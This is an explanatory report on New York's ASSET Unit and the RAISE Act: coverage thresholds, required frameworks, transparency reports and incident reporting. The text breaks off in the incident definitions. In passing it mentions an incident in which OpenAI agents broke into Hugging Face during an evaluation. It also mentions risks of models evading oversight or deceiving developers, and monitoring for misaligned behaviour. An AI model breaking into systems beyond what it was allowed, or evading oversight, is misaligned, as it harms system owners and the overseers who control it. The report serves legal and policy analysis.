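# New York's ASSET Unit and the Enforcement of State AI Safety Law

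## What New York announced and where the unit sits

The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET Unit) is a team in the office of the New York Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer. Attorney General Letitia James announced it on November 17, 2026. The unit will lead enforcement of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law covers companies that train AI models using the most computing power. The largest of these companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all of them must report serious safety incidents to the state. The unit will also help with investigations into chatbots, online scams, privacy and data security.

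State enforcement matters because Congress has been slow. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting the de facto U.S. safety rules for frontier AI companies while Congress struggled to agree on federal standards.

### The announcement

According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, help enforce other state laws on harms from AI, supply technical expertise to investigations across the Attorney General's office, and develop policy proposals. James said in the announcement that promising technologies "should never come at the expense of New Yorkers' safety and privacy."

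The unit's enforcement work extends beyond the RAISE Act. FingerLakes1's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) lists the other laws that the office cited: rules on data security and deceptive business practices, a duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human, bans on distributing harmful intimate images, a law on AI-generated performers in advertisements, and a newly signed law on chatbot features that are unsafe for children. Most of these protect individual consumers, while the RAISE Act addresses accidents and misuse on a scale of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and its heaviest duties fall only on very large companies. StateScoop summarizes the unit's focus as consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, which is clearly weighted toward consumer protection. How the unit will divide its time between the two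 areas is not yet known, and may depend on which complaints arrive first.

Technical help for other investigators, one of the unit's three jobs, could take up a good part of its time. The office has already warned the public about AI-generated impersonations of celebrities that promote investment scams. A lawyer who handles investment fraud can recognize a fraudulent offer but may not know how to establish which tool produced a fake video, or what records the company behind that tool keeps. Every division of the office is likely to face similar problems, and sharing a group of specialists is cheaper than hiring one for each division.

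The office has helped draft policy before. In a September 2026 alert asking workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices, it said it had helped draft the RAISE Act, according to FingerLakes1's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). James had also addressed AI in December 2025, when she and 41 other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, to urge chatbot safeguards for children and vulnerable people, as MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025) reported.

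StateScoop was a little generous in calling the unit "another layer of oversight". The RAISE Act gives the power to sue to "the Attorney General" and does not mention a unit, so James's office would have had the same authority on January 1 without one. The announcement adds people whose main job is to use that authority. This matters because a law with no one assigned to it can go unused for years. But the unit was created by a management decision, so a later attorney general could merge it into another bureau or let it shrink without asking the legislature.

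### Leadership, place and staff

Cristy Phillips will lead the unit. She was previously special counsel for the Economic Justice Division, the part of the office that handles cases about business conduct, such as consumer fraud, antitrust and securities cases. The ASSET Unit will be part of that division and work closely with its Bureau of Internet and Technology, which deals with privacy, data breaches and other online consumer matters.

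The placement suggests that the office expects the unit's investigations to start with the questions the division's lawyers ask any company: what it promised, what it did, and whether it misled anyone. That approach suits the RAISE Act fairly well, because much of the act concerns published statements and required filings, but it is less suited to technical disputes. For example, a consumer fraud lawyer cannot judge from the paperwork alone whether a company competently assessed a model's ability to help build a biological weapon.

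So a good deal depends on whom Phillips can hire. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that recruitment was under way at the time of the announcement, and FingerLakes1 reported that the office was still building the team. Neither outlet gave a headcount or a budget, nor did StateScoop. The RAISE Act takes effect 45 days after the announcement, which leaves little time to recruit engineers who could earn far more at the companies they would be investigating.

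In its coverage of the launch, StateScoop cited a November 2026 survey by an association of state chief information officers, in which 75% of respondents named insufficient staffing as a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. The comparison is loose because those respondents mostly direct the use of AI inside state government rather than investigate private companies, but both kinds of office hire from the same limited pool of people.

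The state is also building technical capacity elsewhere. On November 10, a week before James's announcement, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state's public university system. According to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), the center will bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced AI systems independently. Press reports on the ASSET Unit do not mention any arrangement with the center. Such an arrangement would partly fill the gap in expertise.

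### What a state attorney general does

Each American state has an attorney general, who is the state government's lawyer and enforces many of its laws on behalf of the public. An encyclopedia article on Surf Wiki dates New York's office to 1626, under the Dutch colony of New Netherland. The attorney general heads the Department of Law, advises the executive branch, defends the state in lawsuits and brings cases in its name. The attorney general is elected separately from the governor and acts independently of her. James, a Democrat, has held the office since January 2019.

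Much of the office's work against companies is civil enforcement. The state accuses a person or business of breaking a law and asks a court to order the defendant to pay money or change its conduct. Nobody goes to prison, and the state generally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil penalty goes to the state, so victims seeking compensation would need a claim of their own.

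Suppose a company covered by the RAISE Act publishes a safety plan promising outside testing before every release, then releases a model without it. Lawyers from the ASSET Unit would collect evidence, file a civil suit and ask the judge for a penalty. The company could dispute the facts or argue that its plan allowed exceptions, and the judge would decide. Many cases of this type settle before a ruling, with the company paying and agreeing to terms.

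A regulator, by contrast, can write rules in advance that bind every company in its field, and it often runs the filing systems through which companies show that they comply. Under the RAISE Act, that role belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in New York. The text the state legislature enacted in 2026 authorizes DIGIT to adopt regulations and to consider further reporting requirements, such as having companies send it their safety plans directly. James has no such power under the act. If her lawyers think one of its duties is too vague, they can argue for their reading in court or propose an amendment.

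For the central duties of the RAISE Act, DIGIT receives the reports and writes the rules, and the Attorney General goes to court. The two roles are not completely separate. New York's Department of Law has its own regulations in other fields, and DIGIT can impose some penalties itself, after a hearing, on companies that fail to register or to pay their share of its costs. Private citizens cannot sue under the RAISE Act, so if James's office declines to bring a case over a misleading safety statement, an injured person cannot bring that case under the act instead.

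Enforcement of the act depends on two offices with separate leadership. The Department of Financial Services is part of the governor's administration, while the Attorney General answers directly to voters. The department will hold most of the information, but the Attorney General is the one who can sue over it. The two sides seem to be on good terms for now. Hochul and James appeared together, along with the act's two sponsors, at a press conference on its implementation on September 21, 2026. A future governor and attorney general might get along less well.

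### How the RAISE Act reached its present form

Both houses of the legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, but the bill did not reach Hochul's desk until December, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). She opened negotiations with a complete rewrite, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described as nearly verbatim from SB 53, the frontier AI law that California had adopted that September after lobbying by AI developers. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, bargained some stricter provisions back in, and Hochul signed on December 19, about a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The bill she signed was still the June version, on condition that lawmakers then pass the agreed changes as a chapter amendment, a common practice for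 New York governors. The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article and moved the starting date from ninety days after the bill became law to January 1, 2027. It passed the Assembly on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposed successor, under discussion by November 2026, that would require independent audits and might limit the computing resources of AI companies.

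The rewrite changed the job the ASSET Unit is about to take on. The June bill would have barred companies from releasing unsafe models, but Route Fifty reports that this provision did not survive. It would have let the Attorney General argue in court that a particular model was too dangerous to release. Under the present text, her office will mostly argue about whether a company published what it had to, reported on time, told the truth and followed its own safety plan. The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million, down from $10 million, and a later one $3 million, down from $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

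People who followed the bargaining disagree about how much New York gained from it. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, while Berman and Oberfield, two New York lawyers, wrote that it does not go further in substance than California's. Their view is better supported on the duties themselves, since Morrison Foerster finds that the two states require identical safety plans and transparency reports. New York's additions mostly concern administration and enforcement. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must register with the state. Repeat violations carry higher penalties, and a dedicated office oversees the law. These additions are more useful to someone bringing a case than they may appear, because each one creates a date or a filing that a company can be shown to have missed.

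### The timetable

The unit arrived partway through a sequence of steps that began in September 2026 and runs into the following summer.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | The Attorney General asks AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices | FingerLakes1 |
| November 10, 2026 | DIGIT opens its registration portal for large frontier AI developers | EconoTimes |
| November 17, 2026 | James announces the ASSET Unit | StateScoop |
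| January 1, 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect; deadline for large developers to register | EconoTimes |
| June 2027 | A new law on chatbot features unsafe for children takes effect | FingerLakes1 |

The September alert came more than three months before the RAISE Act could support a lawsuit, so a worker who wrote that month about a concealed safety problem would have been describing conduct the act did not yet cover. In the alert, the office cited the SHIELD Act, New York's data security law, and its broader civil authority over fraud, hacking and privacy violations, which can extend to breaches of federal law such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The office must still rely on these laws for anything an AI company did before January 1, 2027.

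## Which developers and models the RAISE Act covers

The RAISE Act imposes duties only on companies that have trained, or begun to train, at least one very large AI model. Most of these duties apply only if the company also has large revenues, and the model must have some link to New York. The March 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets out these tests.

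### The size of the model

For the act to cover a model, it must first be a foundation model, meaning that its developer trained it on a broad data set and designed it for general output, and that it can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The models behind general chatbots easily meet this definition, but a model that only forecasts hurricanes does not, no matter how much computing its developer used to build it.

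A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its developer uses more than 10^26 operations to train it. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. An earlier version of the act also required a computing cost above $100 million, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, but the final text has no cost requirement.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. A model can also pass the threshold after release. If a company releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 in each of three updates, the third update makes it a frontier model.

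Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the small model can come close to the larger one in ability. The act's earlier text covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final text dropped that provision and does not mention the computing that goes into the larger model. Unless DIGIT or a court decides otherwise, only the computing used in a distilled model's own training now counts toward its total.

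Companies that adapt someone else's model are probably outside the act as well, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing the developer itself has used or intends to use. A startup that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for legal work has used a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. The wording is not entirely clear, because a model's computing total includes the original training run, regardless of who paid for it. DIGIT could settle the point by regulation.

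### The revenue of the company

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. This revenue need not come from AI or from New York. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. A small laboratory controlled by a retail group would therefore have to count the group's sales.

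The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue jumps from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 keeps the lighter duties until January 2028. That delay is temporary, but a laboratory funded by investors might never count as large, because investment is not revenue. It could spend billions of dollars on training and remain exempt from the heavier duties if it sold nothing and no high-revenue parent company controlled it.

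Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed a test that would cover such a laboratory. Its June 2026 framework would apply to developers with either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending, according to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

### The link to New York

The act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The company's headquarters can be anywhere. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so a company in London or Beijing that sells access to customers in Manhattan is deploying its model in the state. New York could have difficulty collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets.

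A foreign developer could stay outside the act by doing no work in New York and refusing customers there. California's law has no such territorial limit, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. New York's act also doesn't cover governments that train their own models, because its duties apply only to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations.

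The act makes no exception for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Publishing the parameters fits the definition of deployment well, since it lets others copy and modify the model. Keeping such a model out of New York is close to impossible, because anyone with the file can run it on a server there. A foreign developer might argue that it does not have to register just because someone else runs a copy in New York, as the registration rule concerns what the developer itself does in the state. That argument looks weak if the developer offered the download to New Yorkers along with everyone else.

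It is harder to tell whether the act covers models that stay inside a company. Using a model internally or giving outside testers access mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment. The act still covers the model if the company developed it partly in New York or operates it there, so an engineering office in Manhattan might be enough. But the act does not make clear whether an employee in New York who uses a model on servers in Oregon is operating it in New York.

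The RAISE Act could cover some very capable unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. If such a model passes the computing threshold and has a link to New York, a large developer must address its risks in its safety framework and internal-use summaries. The developer does not have to publish a transparency report until it releases the model.

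The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed partnership that gives researchers shared computing power, and its associated institute. The university exemption does not cover a professor's startup or, on a literal reading, a university in another state. Few universities could pay for a training run of this size, so the exemption will rarely determine whether the act applies in the near future.

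### Three cases

The table applies the tests to three invented companies. Each has released one general-purpose model in New York and has trained nothing larger.

| | Large model, large revenue | Large model, small revenue | Smaller model, large revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Revenue in the preceding year | $4 billion | $120 million | $4 billion |
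| Status under the act | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered |
| Frontier AI framework | Yes | No | No |
| Transparency report | Yes, with risk assessments | Yes, basic facts only | No |
| Critical safety incident reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internal-use summaries | Yes | No | No |
| Disclosure statement | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |

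A company with a large model and small revenue must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the act's section on civil penalties names only large frontier developers. If the company failed to report an incident, James's office could not use that section to seek a penalty.

The company with the smaller model has no obligations under the act, even if its model outperforms the other two. Lawmakers used the amount of computing as a stand-in for capability, partly because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. This stand-in works only while the most capable models are also the ones that take the most computing to train.

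### Anthropic's training figures

Evidence published in December 2026 suggests that a model's capability is already only loosely linked to the computing used to train it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released data on how the company's models have improved. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

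Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure that day and added that some of the models used considerably less compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that he also said the figure includes reinforcement learning. New York counts reinforcement learning too, so these models appear to fall below the state's threshold.

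Anthropic has not published the training compute for each model. Vladimir Nesov, an outside commenter replying to backslashN, guesses that Mythos and Fable could still be above 10^26 operations, that Opus 5.5 probably is too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it. He had previously estimated the first training run of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 but lowered that estimate after the announcement.

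If he is right about Mythos and Fable, those models make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. One such model is enough to bring the company under the act, but the duties apply only to its frontier models. For an Opus model below the threshold, the act would not require a transparency report or an incident report from Anthropic, even if the model was the most capable available at its release. The company may well publish safety information about the model anyway, but if that information were misleading, the ASSET Unit would probably have to rely on general consumer law.

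According to IT之家, McCandlish similarly said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models. He said it had already left outside regulation a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

The threshold is still useful because the largest training runs will exceed it, and some dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in models of that size. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big run, planned for January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. But as methods improve, developers can reproduce the same abilities with less computing. Nesov estimates that improvements in 2026 reduced the computing needed by roughly a factor of three. On that estimate, a developer could now use 10^26 operations to train a model with the same dangerous abilities as an older one that took 3 × 10^26.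 The new model would fall just outside the act because its training did not exceed 10^26 operations.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that such a low threshold could burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its leading models used at most a tenth of that amount.

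His worry about cost is more persuasive for some companies than for others. Anthropic's proposal has its own revenue and spending tests, which would exempt small developers. It would cover companies that have just grown enough to meet those tests, and 虎嗅网 argues that safety staff, outside evaluations and reporting systems would be a heavy expense for them. If New York instead lowered the compute threshold in its own act from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the act could cover developers of any revenue, though the smaller ones would have only the lighter duties.

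The legislature would almost certainly have to make that change, since a DIGIT rule that replaced a number in the statute would invite a lawsuit. Starting in 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act.

DIGIT can act sooner on a more basic problem, which is that outsiders cannot check how much computing went into training a model. Companies usually keep these figures secret, and Anthropic's announcement showed that public estimates had been too high. The act does not require transparency reports to include computing totals, but it lets DIGIT decide what else large developers must put in their disclosure statements. Asking for the total for each major model, including those just under the threshold, would be a sensible use of that power. California's law at least requires officials reviewing its definitions to consider whether outsiders can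 verify them, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

### Who is likely to register

Neither the act nor the state's announcement of the registration portal names a company, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register. 虎嗅网 lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as the five companies that would meet Anthropic's proposed test. That test has a lower computing threshold than New York's, so the list is only a rough guide to which companies will register with the state.

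DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Press coverage through early December 2026 did not mention a published list, but the deadline was still weeks away. A company missing from the list might have too little revenue, no model above the threshold or no link to New York, or it might be breaking the law. The act also does not require the list to identify models, so even if Anthropic is on it, the list may not show which versions of Claude the act covers.

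## What covered developers must publish and submit

The RAISE Act requires a large frontier developer to produce three kinds of document, in addition to registering with the state and reporting incidents. The developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk, and a transparency report for each new frontier model. It must also send DIGIT confidential summaries of the risks from its own use of its models.

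### The frontier AI framework

The New York State Senate's text requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles ten matters, four of which concern the risk itself. The company must explain how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it chooses safeguards based on the results, how it reviews the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside parties to check its work. A threshold is a level of capability that calls for extra precautions, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon.

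The company must also explain how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces) from theft or tampering, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Finally, it must explain how it draws on outside standards and industry best practice, when it updates the framework and considers a model changed enough to need a new transparency report, and how it makes sure that staff follow the framework.

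The act does not set any thresholds, and Gluck notes that neither New York nor California requires specific tests. Gluck also points out that California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" these matters, while New York requires it to describe how it "handles" them, which may suggest that New York expects more evidence of actual practice. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the act's sponsors listed the requirement for detail among New York's additions to California's law.

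A company must comply with the framework it publishes. If the company has promised to encrypt the weights of unreleased models and an engineer leaves an unencrypted copy on a server, the company has broken the law even if nobody steals the copy. The state does not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed.

### Changing the framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it has thirty days to publish the new version and a justification. The act does not define "material."

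The thirty days allowed for publishing a change to a framework could lead to disputes. Suppose a company drops a promise of outside testing on March 1, releases an untested model on March 10 and publishes the change on March 30. The company could argue that it followed the framework in force on March 10. The ASSET Unit could answer that the company had to follow its published framework, which still contained the promise. The ASSET Unit's reading seems better, because the company's would let it excuse almost any breach afterward.

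A justification also doesn't have to list what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of the revisions. The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. For 64% of these changes, the account either omitted the change or mentioned only its general topic. The accounts omitted 30% of the changes entirely.

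More worryingly, Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently, but the gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions.

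Zhu found no explanation for four revisions by xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. From January 1, the ASSET Unit will have an easy case against a company that publishes such a revision in New York without a justification. A company that publishes three paragraphs of general explanation will probably have met its duty, even if readers cannot tell which promises it removed.

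### Transparency reports

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Whatever the developer's revenue, the report must include seven basic facts: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. The developer does not have to disclose whether the model is dangerous as part of this list.

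A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. A company might report a step like the one OpenAI took when it released GPT-6 Astra, adding automated monitoring for misaligned behavior wherever outside customers' copies of the model use tools. Because the act requires only summaries, a company does not have to publish its test questions or full data.

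The largest developers may have to write little new material because they already publish system cards, which are long technical documents describing a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A system card that contains the required information satisfies both parts of the duty.

The act does not define a substantial modification either, so each large developer's framework has to explain how the company identifies one. A company can report on a modified model in a supplement to an earlier system card, as long as it publishes all the information the act requires for the new version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this format for a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, with separate sections on training, robustness and alignment.

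### Internal-use summaries

Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that transparency reports do not cover unreleased models, which companies sometimes run with fewer safeguards. Narayan's example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Most of the OpenAI agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, running without the safeguards that would normally block high-risk cyber activity.

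The act requires large frontier developers to send DIGIT a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule and DIGIT agrees. A company that assessed nothing during a quarter would seem to have nothing to send. However, its framework must explain how it assesses these risks, and if the framework promises regular assessments, skipping them would violate it.

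DIGIT must restrict access to the summaries and consider passing them to the Attorney General where appropriate. The act also exempts them from New York's public records law, but the exemption cites the wrong section. It refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone requesting the summaries could try to exploit the error, though a court would probably read the clause as the legislature evidently intended.

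### False statements and redactions

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The ban also covers statements outside the required documents, so a blog post or an executive's answer in an interview could violate it.

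The act excuses a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. If careful testing supported the claim and new evidence later disproved it, the company would have a good defense. If its executives sincerely believed the claim but nobody had tested it, the defense would probably fail.

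Companies may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Some redactions are sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped testers with a pathogen could be dangerous. The trade secret exception is easier to abuse, because a company can claim that almost any test result would help its competitors.

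### Checking OpenAI's documents against the list

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a useful test case because the company wrote it to meet California's nearly identical list of requirements. It cites California and European Union law but not New York's. The omission should not matter much, since New York's act does not require a framework to cite it and defines a frontier model by the same amount of computing as California's. The act was not yet in force when OpenAI published the framework, so any gaps described below need fixing but are not violations.

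| Matter | What OpenAI's framework contains | Plainly met or arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, for weapons of mass destruction and for loss of control | Met, though most of the loss-of-control tiers are provisional |
| Safeguards based on results | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable; no set safeguards for each tier | Arguable |
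| Review before release or extensive internal use | A written justification for accepting the risk, informed by an internal advisory group | Met for release, arguable for internal use |
| Outside assessment | Outside experts whom the company "may" consult | Arguable |
| Security of unreleased weights | Encryption, multi-party approval, logging and physical controls | Met |
| Critical safety incidents | Procedures for detection, investigation and outside reporting | Met |
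| Risk from internal use | Coverage "in some cases" | Arguable |
| Standards and best practice | Named standards, with little on how the company applies them | Arguable |
| Updates and modified models | Yearly assessment and triggers for updates; no clear test for a substantial modification | Met for updates, arguable for modified models |
| Internal governance | Compliance reviews and board-level oversight of major updates | Met |

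The weakest point is OpenAI's coverage of internal use. The act covers all catastrophic risk from internal use, with evasion of oversight as one example. OpenAI applies its processes to released models and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms." That wording does not obviously cover an employee who uses an unreleased model to help build a weapon, and OpenAI does not specify which cases it means.

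OpenAI could argue that "may" accurately describes how it handles outside experts, which is all the act requires. James's lawyers could reply that a company that is free never to consult anyone has not explained how it uses third parties. In practice, OpenAI does more than its wording commits it to. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a safety lab.

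The company's reporting on individual models is easier to defend. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, covers two models, Astra and Sol. It gives assessments and results for their biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and has a section on safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both models were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and only Astra reached High for self-improvement.

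These may not be the assessments the act requires, which are those conducted under the company's frontier AI framework. The High and Critical ratings come from OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The governance framework uses numbered tiers, so readers have to work out how the two scales match. OpenAI could answer that the two frameworks together describe its practices. It also might not rely on the card alone, since the governance framework refers to a separate model report as the company's transparency report under California law.

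The report must include basic facts such as intended uses, which are simple to supply. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. A company that described intended uses only on such a page would be taking a small, unnecessary risk.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

The main weakness of these rules is that a company must keep its promises but largely decides what to promise. According to Zhu, xAI's December 2025 framework allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The June 2026 version replaced that number with a general commitment to apply acceptance criteria to each risk. A lawyer could have proved a breach of the earlier version with a single test score, but under the later one would have to argue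 that the company had misjudged the risk.

Companies also try to choose which of their documents will be legally enforceable. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presents a new framework for legal compliance and keeps the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, as a voluntary one. OpenAI (2026) similarly called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it introduced the governance framework.

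The ASSET Unit could challenge this division. The act defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy can fit that definition whatever its title. The argument would be stronger against OpenAI, whose governance framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. Even if the argument failed, the ban on misleading statements would cover what a company tells the public about its voluntary policy.

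Critics made much the same objection to California's law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) says the law provides only "disclosure of intent," while adequate regulation would need verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that the law holds companies to their commitments but objects that it has no systematic way to check them. Both criticisms largely apply to New York's law too.

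The law could make frameworks vaguer, because precise promises now expose a company to lawsuits much more than vague ones do. Competition adds to the pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

The act gives New York one way to deal with vague frameworks. It requires frameworks to be detailed, and its penalties cover failure to publish a "compliant" document. James's office could therefore sue over an empty framework without waiting for the company to break it. Such a case would be difficult until it is settled how much detail is enough, but DIGIT could reduce the uncertainty with a regulation.

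AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a reasonable case for beginning with mandatory transparency, because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. If lawmakers had written particular tests into the act, companies might have to keep running them long after they stopped being informative.

Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines the policies of twelve developers. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's card section by section four days after its release. Such scrutiny can embarrass a company with a weak framework, but will change the framework only if customers, investors or employees care enough.

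DIGIT can add to the reporting and publication duties. Zhu proposes that companies list each material change to their commitments and whether it strengthens or weakens them. A simpler rule would require a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked. In one Anthropic revision that Zhu examined, the redline showed all five material changes, but the company's written summaries did not clearly identify two of them. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its voluntary policy, so producing them evidently takes little work.

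This power probably does not let DIGIT set minimum safety thresholds or order independent audits, since those go beyond reporting and publication. Illinois's frontier AI law itself requires outside audits of large developers, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes. New York's legislature would most likely have to pass a similar requirement.

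## When a safety incident must be reported

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT. The act lists four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or enormous damage, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer. The list uses the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

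The New York State Senate's text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

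- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
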